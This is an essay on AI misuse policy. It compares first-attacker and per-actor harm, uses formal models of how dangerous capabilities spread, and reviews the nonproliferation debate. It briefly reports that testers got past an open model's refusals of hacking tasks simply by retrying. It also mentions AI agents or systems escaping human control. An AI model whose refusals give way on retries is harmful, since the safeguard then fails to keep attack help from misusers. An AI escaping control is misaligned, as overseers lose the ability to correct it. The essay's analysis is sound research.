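# First-attacker and per-actor risk: what slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities buys

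## First-attacker and per-actor risk, and why the difference matters for policy

People can misuse a powerful AI model to cause large-scale harm, for instance by getting its help to make a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Much of AI policy therefore tries to slow the spread, or diffusion, of such capabilities. Governments restrict exports of AI chips, companies keep their strongest models on their own servers, and some researchers want an international ban on publishing certain models. How much harm these measures prevent depends on how harm grows with the number of people who hold the capability.

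In a first-attacker structure, the first successful attack causes nearly all the harm, and later attackers add little. A pathogen that spreads worldwide would fit if a second release would infect few more people. In a per-actor structure, total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of capable actors (people or groups able to carry out the attack, whether or not they want to) and to the time they hold the capability. Online extortion comes close, since each new gang finds its own victims. Anything in between is a mixed structure.

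Suppose that ten people gain the same capability, then a hundred, then a thousand, and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of carrying out a successful attack. This attack rate is an average over the many who would never try and the few who would. Multiplying it by the number of people gives the expected number of successful attacks per year. The harm columns below show harm over one year, measured in units of the harm from one attack.

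| People with the capability | Expected number of attacks | Expected harm, per-actor structure | Expected harm, first-attacker structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The last column is the chance that at least one of n people succeeds, which is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With ten people, the two structures are almost indistinguishable, because one attack is unlikely and two are very rare. The gap widens as the number of people grows. Going from a hundred people to a thousand adds nine attacks' worth of harm in the per-actor structure and 0.37 in the first-attacker structure. The gap also widens over time. A second year with a thousand capable actors adds another ten attacks' worth of harm in the per-actor structure and almost none in the first-attacker structure, because the damage is already done.

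In arguments about AI misuse, people often confuse how much harm one attack does, whether one hospital's ransom or a million deaths, with how much harm further attacks would add. Someone who warns that a single attack could be catastrophic is describing the harm from that attack, which does not imply that a second would add nothing. Two different engineered pandemics might well be twice as bad as one.

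### Three ways to slow diffusion

"Slowing diffusion" can mean delaying the first release, as when a developer finishes a model but keeps it in-house. It can also mean delaying the first malicious actor's access, as when a developer sells the model's services but vets customers and blocks dangerous requests. Or it can mean slowing the spread after some malicious actors have the capability, so that a hundred people have it a year later instead of a thousand. Restricted access can quickly become wider access. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and a week later a copy leaked online (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*).

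In the per-actor structure, all three kinds of delay reduce harm, and slowing the later spread may reduce it most. In the example, holding the pool at a hundred people for a year prevents nine attacks, even if some of the hundred have already attacked. In the first-attacker structure, the same delay prevents an expected 0.37 attacks if nobody has attacked yet, and none once somebody has. Most of the benefit there comes from keeping the capability from the first few people who would use it. Even that benefit may be temporary. If a thousand people eventually get the capability and nothing else has changed, the delay only postpones the catastrophe, whereas a year's delay in the per-actor case permanently removes a year of attacks.

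Holding back a release is also the bluntest of these measures, since it denies the model to people who would use it for medicine or defence. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (2023), they write that the closer an intervention comes to the capability itself, the more legitimate use it tends to block.

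### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

An open-weight model can't be recalled once it is released, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters (the numbers that training produces). Users can run the model privately and adapt it, and no provider can alter or withdraw their copy. For the same reasons, the developer can no longer monitor use or ban a user. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a test report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a small example of how little the remaining safeguards may do. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by trying the same tasks a few more times.

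A single developer can give everyone a capability by publishing it, so the number of capable actors can jump overnight. As costs fall, more developers are able to do this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Over time, f_h rises as chips improve and f_a rises as algorithms improve. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Under the "performance effect", a given sum buys more performance, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few rich developers and spread from there. The paper's example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017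 and $5 in 2021. The model treats computing power as the main determinant of what an AI system can do, though Pilz and colleagues note that training a large model also takes skilled engineers.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability is currently falling by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. The top of that range matches the figure in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is based partly on subjective weights for different capability levels. Chip performance per dollar has also grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If training costs follow both trends, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.1 million after three years at the slow end of the range or after one year at the fast end.

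Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching the same scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the cost of running the newest, best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. A regulator watching the frontier therefore has a few increasingly expensive projects to monitor, but containing one particular capability means monitoring more people every year. *The Closing Window* predicts that controls on computing power will become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

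Export controls, training licences and keeping model parameters secret mostly delay attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. They would prevent access altogether only if costs stopped falling while attackers still couldn't afford them, or if enforcement tightened as fast as costs fell.

### The dispute over nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually explicit case for keeping dangerous models from terrorists and small pariah states. It proposes a rule for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses. If a technology favours defenders, it should spread freely. If it favours attackers and the harm can scale to a catastrophe, governments should restrict it. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, whether to restrict it is debatable. The paper would restrict AI for biology and for attacks on critical infrastructure, because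 cures take longer to develop than pathogens and because the software in power and water systems often goes unpatched for years.

Their programme has three parts. States would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would guard model parameters against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, though the authors think it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Models available for public use would have safeguards and, for sensitive uses, identity checks. The authors also want an international red line against publishing the parameters of any model that matches an expert virologist's skill. They think publication may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build a bioweapon.

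Parts of this argument assume a first-attacker structure. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can become a worldwide calamity, and Hendrycks and colleagues hold that one person who unleashes one sufficiently capable AI agent could cause a permanent loss of control. Their picture of infrastructure hacking, with novices automating attacks at scale, is closer to per-actor harm. In both cases, the argument depends on the premise that attackers keep their advantage. If defences never catch up, access has to stay closed permanently. That is hard to achieve in a first-attacker structure, because a single leak can defeat it, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their chip-security features would reduce smuggling without ending it. A partial reduction helps a good deal under either structure while the pool is small, as with the ten people in the table, but it helps little in the first-attacker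 case once the pool is large.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the premises behind nonproliferation. She agrees that AI may make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, that present defences are unreliable, and that even one attack could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that only lasting restrictions on access can help, because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. She separates "frontier targets", such as keeping track of who can build the most advanced system, from "fixed-capability targets", such as keeping novices from engineering smallpox. Chip controls may work for frontier targets. For fixed-capability targets, she asks the reader to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil were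 enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Controls on uranium would become more invasive and less effective as the amount needed shrank.

Toner's alternative starts from what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by overhauling security at infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and building the capacity to scale up vaccines. Toner offers these as sketches and says she isn't an expert in either field. Society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and by delaying their general release.

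Toner's argument is compatible with a first-attacker structure. It depends on defences improving enough before the delay ends, and she acknowledges that this may not happen. Several threats could arrive at once, infrastructure operators might prove very hard to reform, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape control.

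Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose restriction more strongly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation makes society brittle because it depends on a single barrier, which a leak or a cheaper training method can bring down at once, and because it draws attention away from the places attackers would target. They prefer resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, and would build much of it in advance. An attacker with a chatbot's advice still has to obtain materials and equipment and master laboratory work, and society can obstruct those steps wherever the advice came from. They also argue that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers, so restricting these tools would backfire unless that balance changes.

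The two authors describe the drawbacks of restriction in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who have not caused them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they expect restrictions to escalate to licences, limits on open-weight models and control over what researchers may publish. They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

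Learning from attacks, which is part of resilience, works better when risk is per-actor. A society that suffers many separate, survivable attacks can learn from the early ones and repair its weak points before the later ones. If the first attack does nearly all the harm, only the defences already in place can help. But when risk is per-actor, denying access to each additional person also reduces harm. To oppose restriction in that case, the resilience camp must also argue that wide access strengthens defenders more than attackers, or that the burdens of enforcement outweigh its benefits.

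Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a chain from a capability's development and diffusion to its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Governments can both restrict a capability's development and diffusion and adapt to the later stages, by making misuse harder to attempt, making attempts fail, or limiting the damage when they succeed. In the table, restrictions keep down the number of people in the left-hand column, while adaptation lowers the 1 percent attack rate or reduces the harm each attack does.

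The camps disagree less about short delays than their slogans suggest. Toner values the current practice, in which developers keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, and she supports limited, targeted efforts to delay wide availability. She reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two and time for defenders to adapt, though Hendrycks and colleagues want nonproliferation to last indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access might help in the short run. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) later repeat the point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, writing that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they still expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

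They disagree about how much time restrictions give defenders and what defenders would do with it. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, and conclude that other work is more urgent. Their estimate fits AISI's measured lag of four to seven months in hacking ability. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), written after Anthropic's Mythos model showed a sharp rise in hacking ability, warns that the effort to keep such models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable systems. Toner sees a short window as a reason to hurry. The value of a few months depends on how quickly defences improve during them, and on whether a single attacker at the end of the window could still do most of the harm.

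## What the formal models say about slower spread

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes the extreme case of diffusion, in which anyone can make a weapon of mass destruction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easier way, using only a battery, a metal object and some glass. He thinks secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery and someone would eventually have published it. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries either, and attackers would have destroyed many cities.

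He calls a technology an "easy nuke", or a Type-1 vulnerability, if it is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with unusual motives would almost certainly devastate civilisation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He calls the people who would do this, even if it greatly harmed them, the "apocalyptic residual". They might act out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen.

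Bostrom's category covers both first-attacker and per-actor structures. The easy-nukes scenario is per-actor, because each bomb destroys one city and devastating civilisation takes hundreds of bombers, who need not know of one another. Bostrom contrasts it with "moderately easy bio-doom", in which a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to make a pathogen, but a single release kills billions, so the first team to succeed does nearly all the damage. He expects such a world to last only a few years, since both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons. If the same team could build only one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive.

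### The chance that somebody is malicious

Suppose a share m of people would carry out an attack if they could, and N people chosen at random gain the capability. The chance that none of them is malicious is (1 − m)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ. If one person in a thousand is malicious, that chance is 1.0 percent for 10 people, 9.5 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. Each of the first few people adds about 0.1 percentage points, but the thousandth adds less than 0.04 because somebody malicious probably has the capability already.

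The result depends heavily on m, the share of actors who are malicious. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If m is one in a million, a pool of 1,000 capable actors has only a 0.1 percent chance of including a malicious one, and the chance reaches 50 percent at about 690,000 people. Limiting a capability to 1,000 people therefore gives nearly complete protection at that value of m, but if m is high enough, the group will more likely than not include a malicious actor.

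Bostrom doubts that shrinking the apocalyptic residual would help much. He estimates that halving it would remove only 5 or 10 percent of the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. One invention might let an average person kill a million people, and another might let the same person kill everybody. He treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. If the number of attackers needed could be anywhere from a thousandth of the present residual to all of it, halving the residual prevents devastation only when more than half of the present residual is needed. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is log 2 / log 1,000, or 10 percent, of the range. If the range extends down to a millionth, the figure is 5 percent. Halving the number of people who can obtain the technology would remove the same 5 or 10 percent, because it would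 also halve the number of malicious people who have it.

Bostrom's estimate applies once ordinary people can use a technology. He is more hopeful about the early period, when a technology may still need special equipment and only the staff of certain laboratories can use it. Screening those staff could reduce the risk noticeably for several years. In the longer term, he argues, only very effective policing of individuals, with near-universal surveillance, could contain a Type-1 vulnerability. He considers censorship a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover what one group suppresses.

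The share m can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise many members of the apocalyptic residual, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed list of people. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, surveillance harsh enough to keep N low could raise m. Ćirković has no data on the size of the effect and argues mainly from fiction and histories of totalitarianism. Bostrom also expects that one nuclear attack would put the idea into other people's minds. More would-be attackers would matter a great deal if harm is per-actor, but very little if the first attack has done nearly all the damage.

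### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Hanson is sceptical of the common claim that technology is making small groups more destructive, and had not yet seen a data series showing this for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

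Hanson also worries about designing governments around very unlikely disasters. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme scenario that calls for more government, there may be another that calls for less, such as a surveillance state turning on its citizens.

The historical evidence counts against a steady rise in the power of individuals. It bears less on the sudden discovery Bostrom has in mind, since easily made nuclear weapons would have broken every earlier trend within a few years. Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable. Bostrom calls that an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the world is not vulnerable. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an expert in explosives that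 the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen suggests that experts' sense of what is possible reflects what they already know.

Nielsen's own criticism is that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. He adds that an invention's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire does less harm in a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire service, and whether a microbe starts a pandemic depends on people's existing immunity. The same is true of the quantities in the models below. An attack rate describes a technology in a society with particular police, vaccines and software updates, and it may be quite different ten years later.

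### Adding time

A malicious person may need years to succeed, or may become malicious only later. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (John Sotos, 2019) includes time in the calculation. Sotos is trying to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many planets. He proposes that civilisations learn to engineer pathogens before they learn to settle other stars, and that one of their members then destroys them.

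In Sotos's model, E people can make a civilisation-ending pathogen, and each has the same small probability P of doing so in any year. Civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)ᴱʸ. Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(EP) years when P is small. Sotos uses PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate E at 179,765 authors. If P is one in ten million, EP is 0.018 and the median is about 39 years.

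Even with P at one in ten million, the yearly risk is 1.8 percent, which compounds to 16 percent over ten years and 83 percent over a hundred. Since E and P enter the formula only as a product, halving the number of capable actors has the same effect as halving the rate at which each attacks. Either change would extend the median from 39 years to 77. Sotos calculates that only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would outlast 80 times the median. That figure is one half multiplied by itself 80 times, so it depends heavily on the assumption that the risk stays constant. A civilisation that developed good defences after a century would avoid most of the risk from then on.

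In Sotos's limiting case, P equals 1, so even a single capable actor is certain to end civilisation within the year. Reducing the number of capable actors from a million to one therefore achieves nothing, and only reducing it to zero helps. Much of the intuition that slowing diffusion is pointless against a final catastrophe comes from cases like this. Bostrom has the same case in mind when he writes that, for some vulnerabilities, shrinking the apocalyptic residual is useless unless it shrinks to nothing. The conclusion reverses with Sotos's own estimate of P. One capable actor would then have a median wait of about seven million years before attacking, so how long civilisation survives depends almost entirely on the number of capable actors.

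The mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already proposed that civilisations destroy themselves once an individual can design a pathogen that kills everyone. In Cooper's calculation, as Sotos describes it, a civilisation can survive an attack. The figures Sotos attributes to Cooper imply about 1,000 attacks a year and a lifespan of some 8,000 years, so a civilisation would survive about eight million attacks before a fatal one. That is hard to reconcile with pathogens meant to kill everyone, so at least one of these figures is suspect.

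If each attack has a chance q of ending civilisation, the median survival time becomes 0.7/(qEP). With Sotos's numbers and q at one in a thousand, civilisation would have a median survival time of about 39,000 years but suffer an attack every 56 years on average. Halving the number of capable actors would halve the frequency of those attacks, whatever its effect on long-term survival. So any survivable attack that kills people adds some per-actor harm, even where the worst outcome can happen only once.

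### The value of preventing part of an attack

Sotos's formula assumes a constant number of capable actors, all with the same attack rate. A more general version drops both assumptions and gives each capable actor its own probability p of carrying out a successful attack in each year. The sum of these probabilities over all actors and years is the expected number of attacks, Λ. If the probabilities are small and independent, the probability of no attack is the product of all the terms (1 − p), which is very nearly e^(−Λ). The probability of at least one attack is therefore about 1 − e^(−Λ).

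In a per-actor structure, expected harm is proportional to Λ, the expected number of attacks. In a first-attacker structure, it is proportional to 1 − e^(−Λ), whose slope is e^(−Λ), so a small reduction in Λ is worth e^(−Λ) times what it is worth in the per-actor structure. This factor is the chance that nobody else attacks, and it applies because stopping one attacker averts the catastrophe only if no other attacker would have caused it.

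The table shows what happens in a first-attacker structure when a policy halves Λ.

| Expected number of attacks, Λ | Chance of catastrophe | Chance after halving Λ | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

When attackers are rare, the risk of a final catastrophe behaves like per-actor risk. At Λ = 0.01, for example, halving Λ cuts both the chance of a final catastrophe and per-actor harm by about half. From around Λ = 1, halving it reduces the chance of a final catastrophe noticeably less than it reduces per-actor harm. By Λ = 10, a policy that stops half of all attacks makes almost no difference to whether at least one succeeds. The relative fall in the last column is 1/(1 + e^(Λ/2)), which drops from one half towards zero as Λ grows.

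Halving Λ lowers the chance of catastrophe by the most percentage points when that chance starts in the middle of the range. Halving Λ from 1.4 to 0.7 lowers the chance from 75 to 50 percent, while halving it from 0.01 lowers the chance by only half a percentage point. People who think a catastrophe is quite unlikely or nearly certain should therefore expect less from a partial restriction than people who put the chance near 75 percent.

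Λ also depends on the length of the period considered. With Sotos's estimates, Λ is 0.18 over ten years, and halving the number of capable actors would lower the chance of catastrophe from 16 to 9 percent. Over 200 years Λ is 3.6, and the same halving would lower the chance only from 97 to 83 percent. The relevant period is the time during which an attack could still succeed. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technology and closes when society can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. If vaccines or detectors would close it after ten years, the ten-year figure applies. If no defence is possible, Λ keeps growing as long as anyone holds the capability.

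Nobody knows Λ to within a factor of ten. If it could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely, the average chance of catastrophe is 54 percent, and halving Λ lowers it to 49 percent. That removes about a tenth of the risk, which is close to Bostrom's estimate, and for much the same reason. In most of the range, Λ is either so low that there is little risk to remove or so high that halving it changes little. Halving makes a large difference only in the band between, which is a little over one factor of ten wide. Cutting Λ by a factor of a hundred lowers the average chance from 54 to 21 percent. Better estimates of attack rates would show which policies can bring Λ into the band where further cuts greatly reduce the risk.

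### Buying time

The calculations so far treat a catastrophe as equally bad whenever it happens, but most people would rather it happened later. Bostrom remarks that even if devastation were unavoidable, many would prefer it to come after they and their loved ones had died. Delay also leaves more time to build defences that might prevent the attack.

To estimate how long slower diffusion delays the first attack, suppose that the number of capable actors starts at zero and grows steadily by g a year, and that each has the same attack rate λ. After t years, the gt capable actors together produce λgt attacks a year. The expected number of attacks by then is Λ = λgt²/2, so the chance that none has happened is e^(−λgt²/2). The mean wait for the first attack is the area under that curve, which is √(π/(2λg)).

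If each person with the capability attacks at a rate of 1 percent a year, the mean wait for the first attack is 2.8 years when the pool grows by 20 people a year (λg = 0.2). It is 4.0 years when the pool grows by 10 people a year (λg = 0.1).

| Years since the first person gained access | Chance of an attack so far, 20 new people a year | Chance of an attack so far, 10 new people a year |
|---|---|---|
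| 1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 59% | 36% |
| 5 | 92% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Slowing diffusion postpones the catastrophe by an average of 1.2 years, even though the ten-year row shows almost no reduction in risk. If a vaccine or a security overhaul were due to remove the danger at the end of the third year, halving the growth rate would cut the chance of catastrophe from 59 to 36 percent.

Because the formula contains a square root, halving the growth rate lengthens the wait by only 41 percent, and doubling the wait requires cutting the growth rate to a quarter. In Sotos's model, where the pool is constant, halving the number of capable actors doubles the wait. Slowing growth has a smaller effect because the pool still reaches a hundred capable actors, just later.

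Keeping the capability from everyone for one more year adds exactly one year to the wait, however fast the pool then grows. In the example, halving the growth rate adds slightly more. Letting the pool grow to 20 people in the first year and then holding it there adds the most, raising the mean wait from 2.8 years to 5.5. But a permanent cap is also the hardest of the three to enforce, because the cost of a given capability keeps falling.

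Falling costs may make the pool of capable actors grow exponentially. If the pool doubles every year, halving it at the start delays the first attack by at most one year, because one more doubling makes up the difference. A tenfold reduction delays it by at most 3.3 years. Each halving adds at most one doubling time to the delay, so a one-off reduction delays the attack less when the capability spreads faster.

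The value of a delay depends on the risk in each month it covers. Bostrom argues that each scientist has some effect on when a dangerous discovery comes, even if, as scientists sometimes say to excuse such work, someone else would do it anyway. A shift of one month could matter, in his view, if the technology poses a significant risk every month until defences are in place. In the faster-growing pool above, the monthly chance of attack is about 1.7 percent after one year and about 5 percent after three. Getting defences a month sooner therefore averts about three times as much risk after three years as after one, provided that the catastrophe has not already happened.

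### Whom a restriction delays

In the models of Bostrom and Sotos, shrinking the pool of actors has the same effect whoever leaves it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Daniel Commey asks whom a restriction keeps out. He considers a developer that already has a powerful model and can either withhold it or publish its parameters. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can still get a comparable capability by stealing the parameters, training a copy on the original's outputs or using a rival's release. Defenders with few resources often can't, and opportunistic attackers usually have even fewer alternatives.

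Commey assumes that members of each group obtain an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate. The average waits in the paper's baseline, which are assumed rather than measured, are 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. If a group's rate is r per year, the share still without a substitute after t years is e^(−rt), and publication would give only that share something new. After two years, that is 15 percent of sophisticated adversaries, 25 percent of defenders, and still nearly 100 percent of opportunistic attackers with no alternatives. Withholding the model therefore delays opportunists the most, then defenders, then sophisticated adversaries.

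When one attack can do all the harm, the benefit of withholding a model depends on how likely others are to attack anyway. Suppose that publishing a model would lead to one expected attack by opportunists over some period, and that withholding it would prevent opportunists' attacks entirely. If sophisticated adversaries account for another 0.1 expected attacks either way, withholding the model reduces the chance of catastrophe from 67 percent to less than 10 percent. If they account for 3 expected attacks, it reduces the chance only from 98 to 95 percent. In the per-actor case, where each attack adds to the harm, withholding the model prevents one expected attack's worth of harm in both scenarios. In the first-attacker case, advocates of restriction therefore weaken their argument for withholding this model when they stress how many other actors will soon have the capability anyway.

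Some developers give a new model to selected defenders before anyone else. In Commey's model, this helps only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate s and the private period before release lasts τ years, the probability of success is μ/(μ + s) × (1 − e^(−(μ + s)τ)). Suppose that defenders need six months on average, adversaries keep their baseline rate and the private period lasts a year. The defenders then succeed 64 percent of the time. Extending the private period indefinitely would raise that only to 68 percent, because adversaries would often find a substitute before the defenders finished. Cutting the defenders' average time to three months would raise it to 80 percent. At these rates, helping defenders install patches faster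 improves their chances more than a longer private period does.

Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Publication also brings in opportunists and cannot be undone, and any of the four release policies in the paper can be best under some assumptions. The model takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input, so it cannot show whether that harm would come mostly from the first attack. It also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption would fail if a rival openly released a substitute, because everyone would get it on the same day.

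### Whether a malicious actor already has access

All these calculations depend on how many people have the capability now, and the first-attacker calculation also depends on whether any of them is malicious. Nobody can observe this directly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use. The developer of an open-weight model can't, and users can also pass copies on to others, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. A thief who steals the parameters of an unreleased model has good reason to keep quiet. Successful secrecy is also hard to observe. Bostrom notes that scientific self-censorship looks ineffective in the known cases, but that a fully successful attempt might never appear in the public record.

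The absence of attacks is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some malicious actor has the capability, and that such an actor would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding each year. After one quiet year, the official should lower the 50 percent estimate to 44 percent. After five quiet years, it would still be 25 percent. If the actor needed several years to prepare, the early quiet years would be even weaker evidence.

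An official facing a per-actor risk can act without knowing whether a malicious actor already has access, but in a first-attacker structure the value of a restriction depends on the answer. If any malicious actor with access is sure to succeed eventually, keeping others out can prevent the catastrophe only if no malicious actor has access yet. An official who thinks there is a 50% chance that none does should value the restriction at half what it would be worth if the capability were known to be secure. The claim that a capability is "already out there" makes restriction worthless only if it is close to certain. A leaked file does not establish that claim, because the people who downloaded the file may include nobody both able and willing to attack.

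## Mixed models: unequal actors, self-spreading attacks and improving defences

The formulas so far mostly assume that every capable actor has the same attack rate, that attacks are independent and that defences stay fixed. Few real threats meet all three assumptions. Some people are much more likely to attack than others, some weapons spread by themselves, and attackers and defenders both react to events. Each of these changes the value of a delay.

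### Unequal actors

Suppose that 1,000 people will eventually gain a capability. Ten of them are dedicated attackers, each with a 10 percent chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, and the other 990 each have a 0.1 percent chance. The expected number of attacks is about two a year, half from each group, and the chance of at least one attack in a year is 87 percent. If a policy holds the pool at 100 people, the effect depends on how many of them are dedicated attackers.

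| The 100 people with access | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dedicated attackers, 90 others | 1.09 | 68% |
| One dedicated attacker, 99 others | 0.20 | 18% |
| No dedicated attackers | 0.10 | 10% |

If access comes in random order, as in the middle row, cutting the pool by 90 percent prevents 90 percent of attacks. If the dedicated attackers get access first, the same cut prevents only 45 percent. They might well be first, because they have the most reason to hunt for a leaked copy or a way around a block. The opposite order is also plausible. The first people to use a new model are usually the developer's staff and vetted customers, who are probably less likely than average to attack. In that case, the people still waiting for access are more dangerous than those who have it, and slowing the later spread prevents more attacks than you would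 expect from the size of the pool.

Attackers differ in skill as well as motive. If the most skilled gain access first, each later one may add less harm. Suppose that, compared with the first actor, the second adds half as much harm, the third adds a third as much, and so on. Ten actors then do 2.9 times the harm of one, a hundred 5.2 times and a thousand 7.5 times. Limiting access to a hundred actors instead of a thousand prevents 31 percent of the harm, compared with 90 percent if all actors were equally dangerous. An AI model that made novices nearly as capable as experts would make this decline less steep and bring the risk closer to the per-actor model.

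In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos claims that, for a given average attack rate P, any inequality among actors shortens survival, so his estimates are a best case. The claim holds if the actors really differ. If a hundred actors each have a 1 percent attack rate, the probability that they all refrain for a year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 percent. If fifty have a rate of 2 percent and fifty have a rate of zero, the probability is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4 percent. If one actor is certain to attack and the other 99 never would, the average is still 1 percent but the probability is zero. Inequality lowers the probability because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal. The effect is tiny unless some actor's attack rate is high.

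The claim fails if all the actors share the same rate but nobody knows what it is. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero for everyone. The chance of a quiet year is then the average of 13 percent (0.98¹⁰⁰) and 100 percent, which is 57 percent, compared with 36.6 percent for a known rate of 1 percent. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 50 percent, compared with 0.004 percent for the known rate. Sotos bases his claim on the positive exponent in the survival formula, (1 − P)ᴱʸ, but that exponent has the opposite effect. It makes the curve bend upwards, so averaging over several possible values of P gives a higher chance of survival than using the average P. His median of 39 years is therefore not a best case for someone who is unsure of P.

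### The least careful developer

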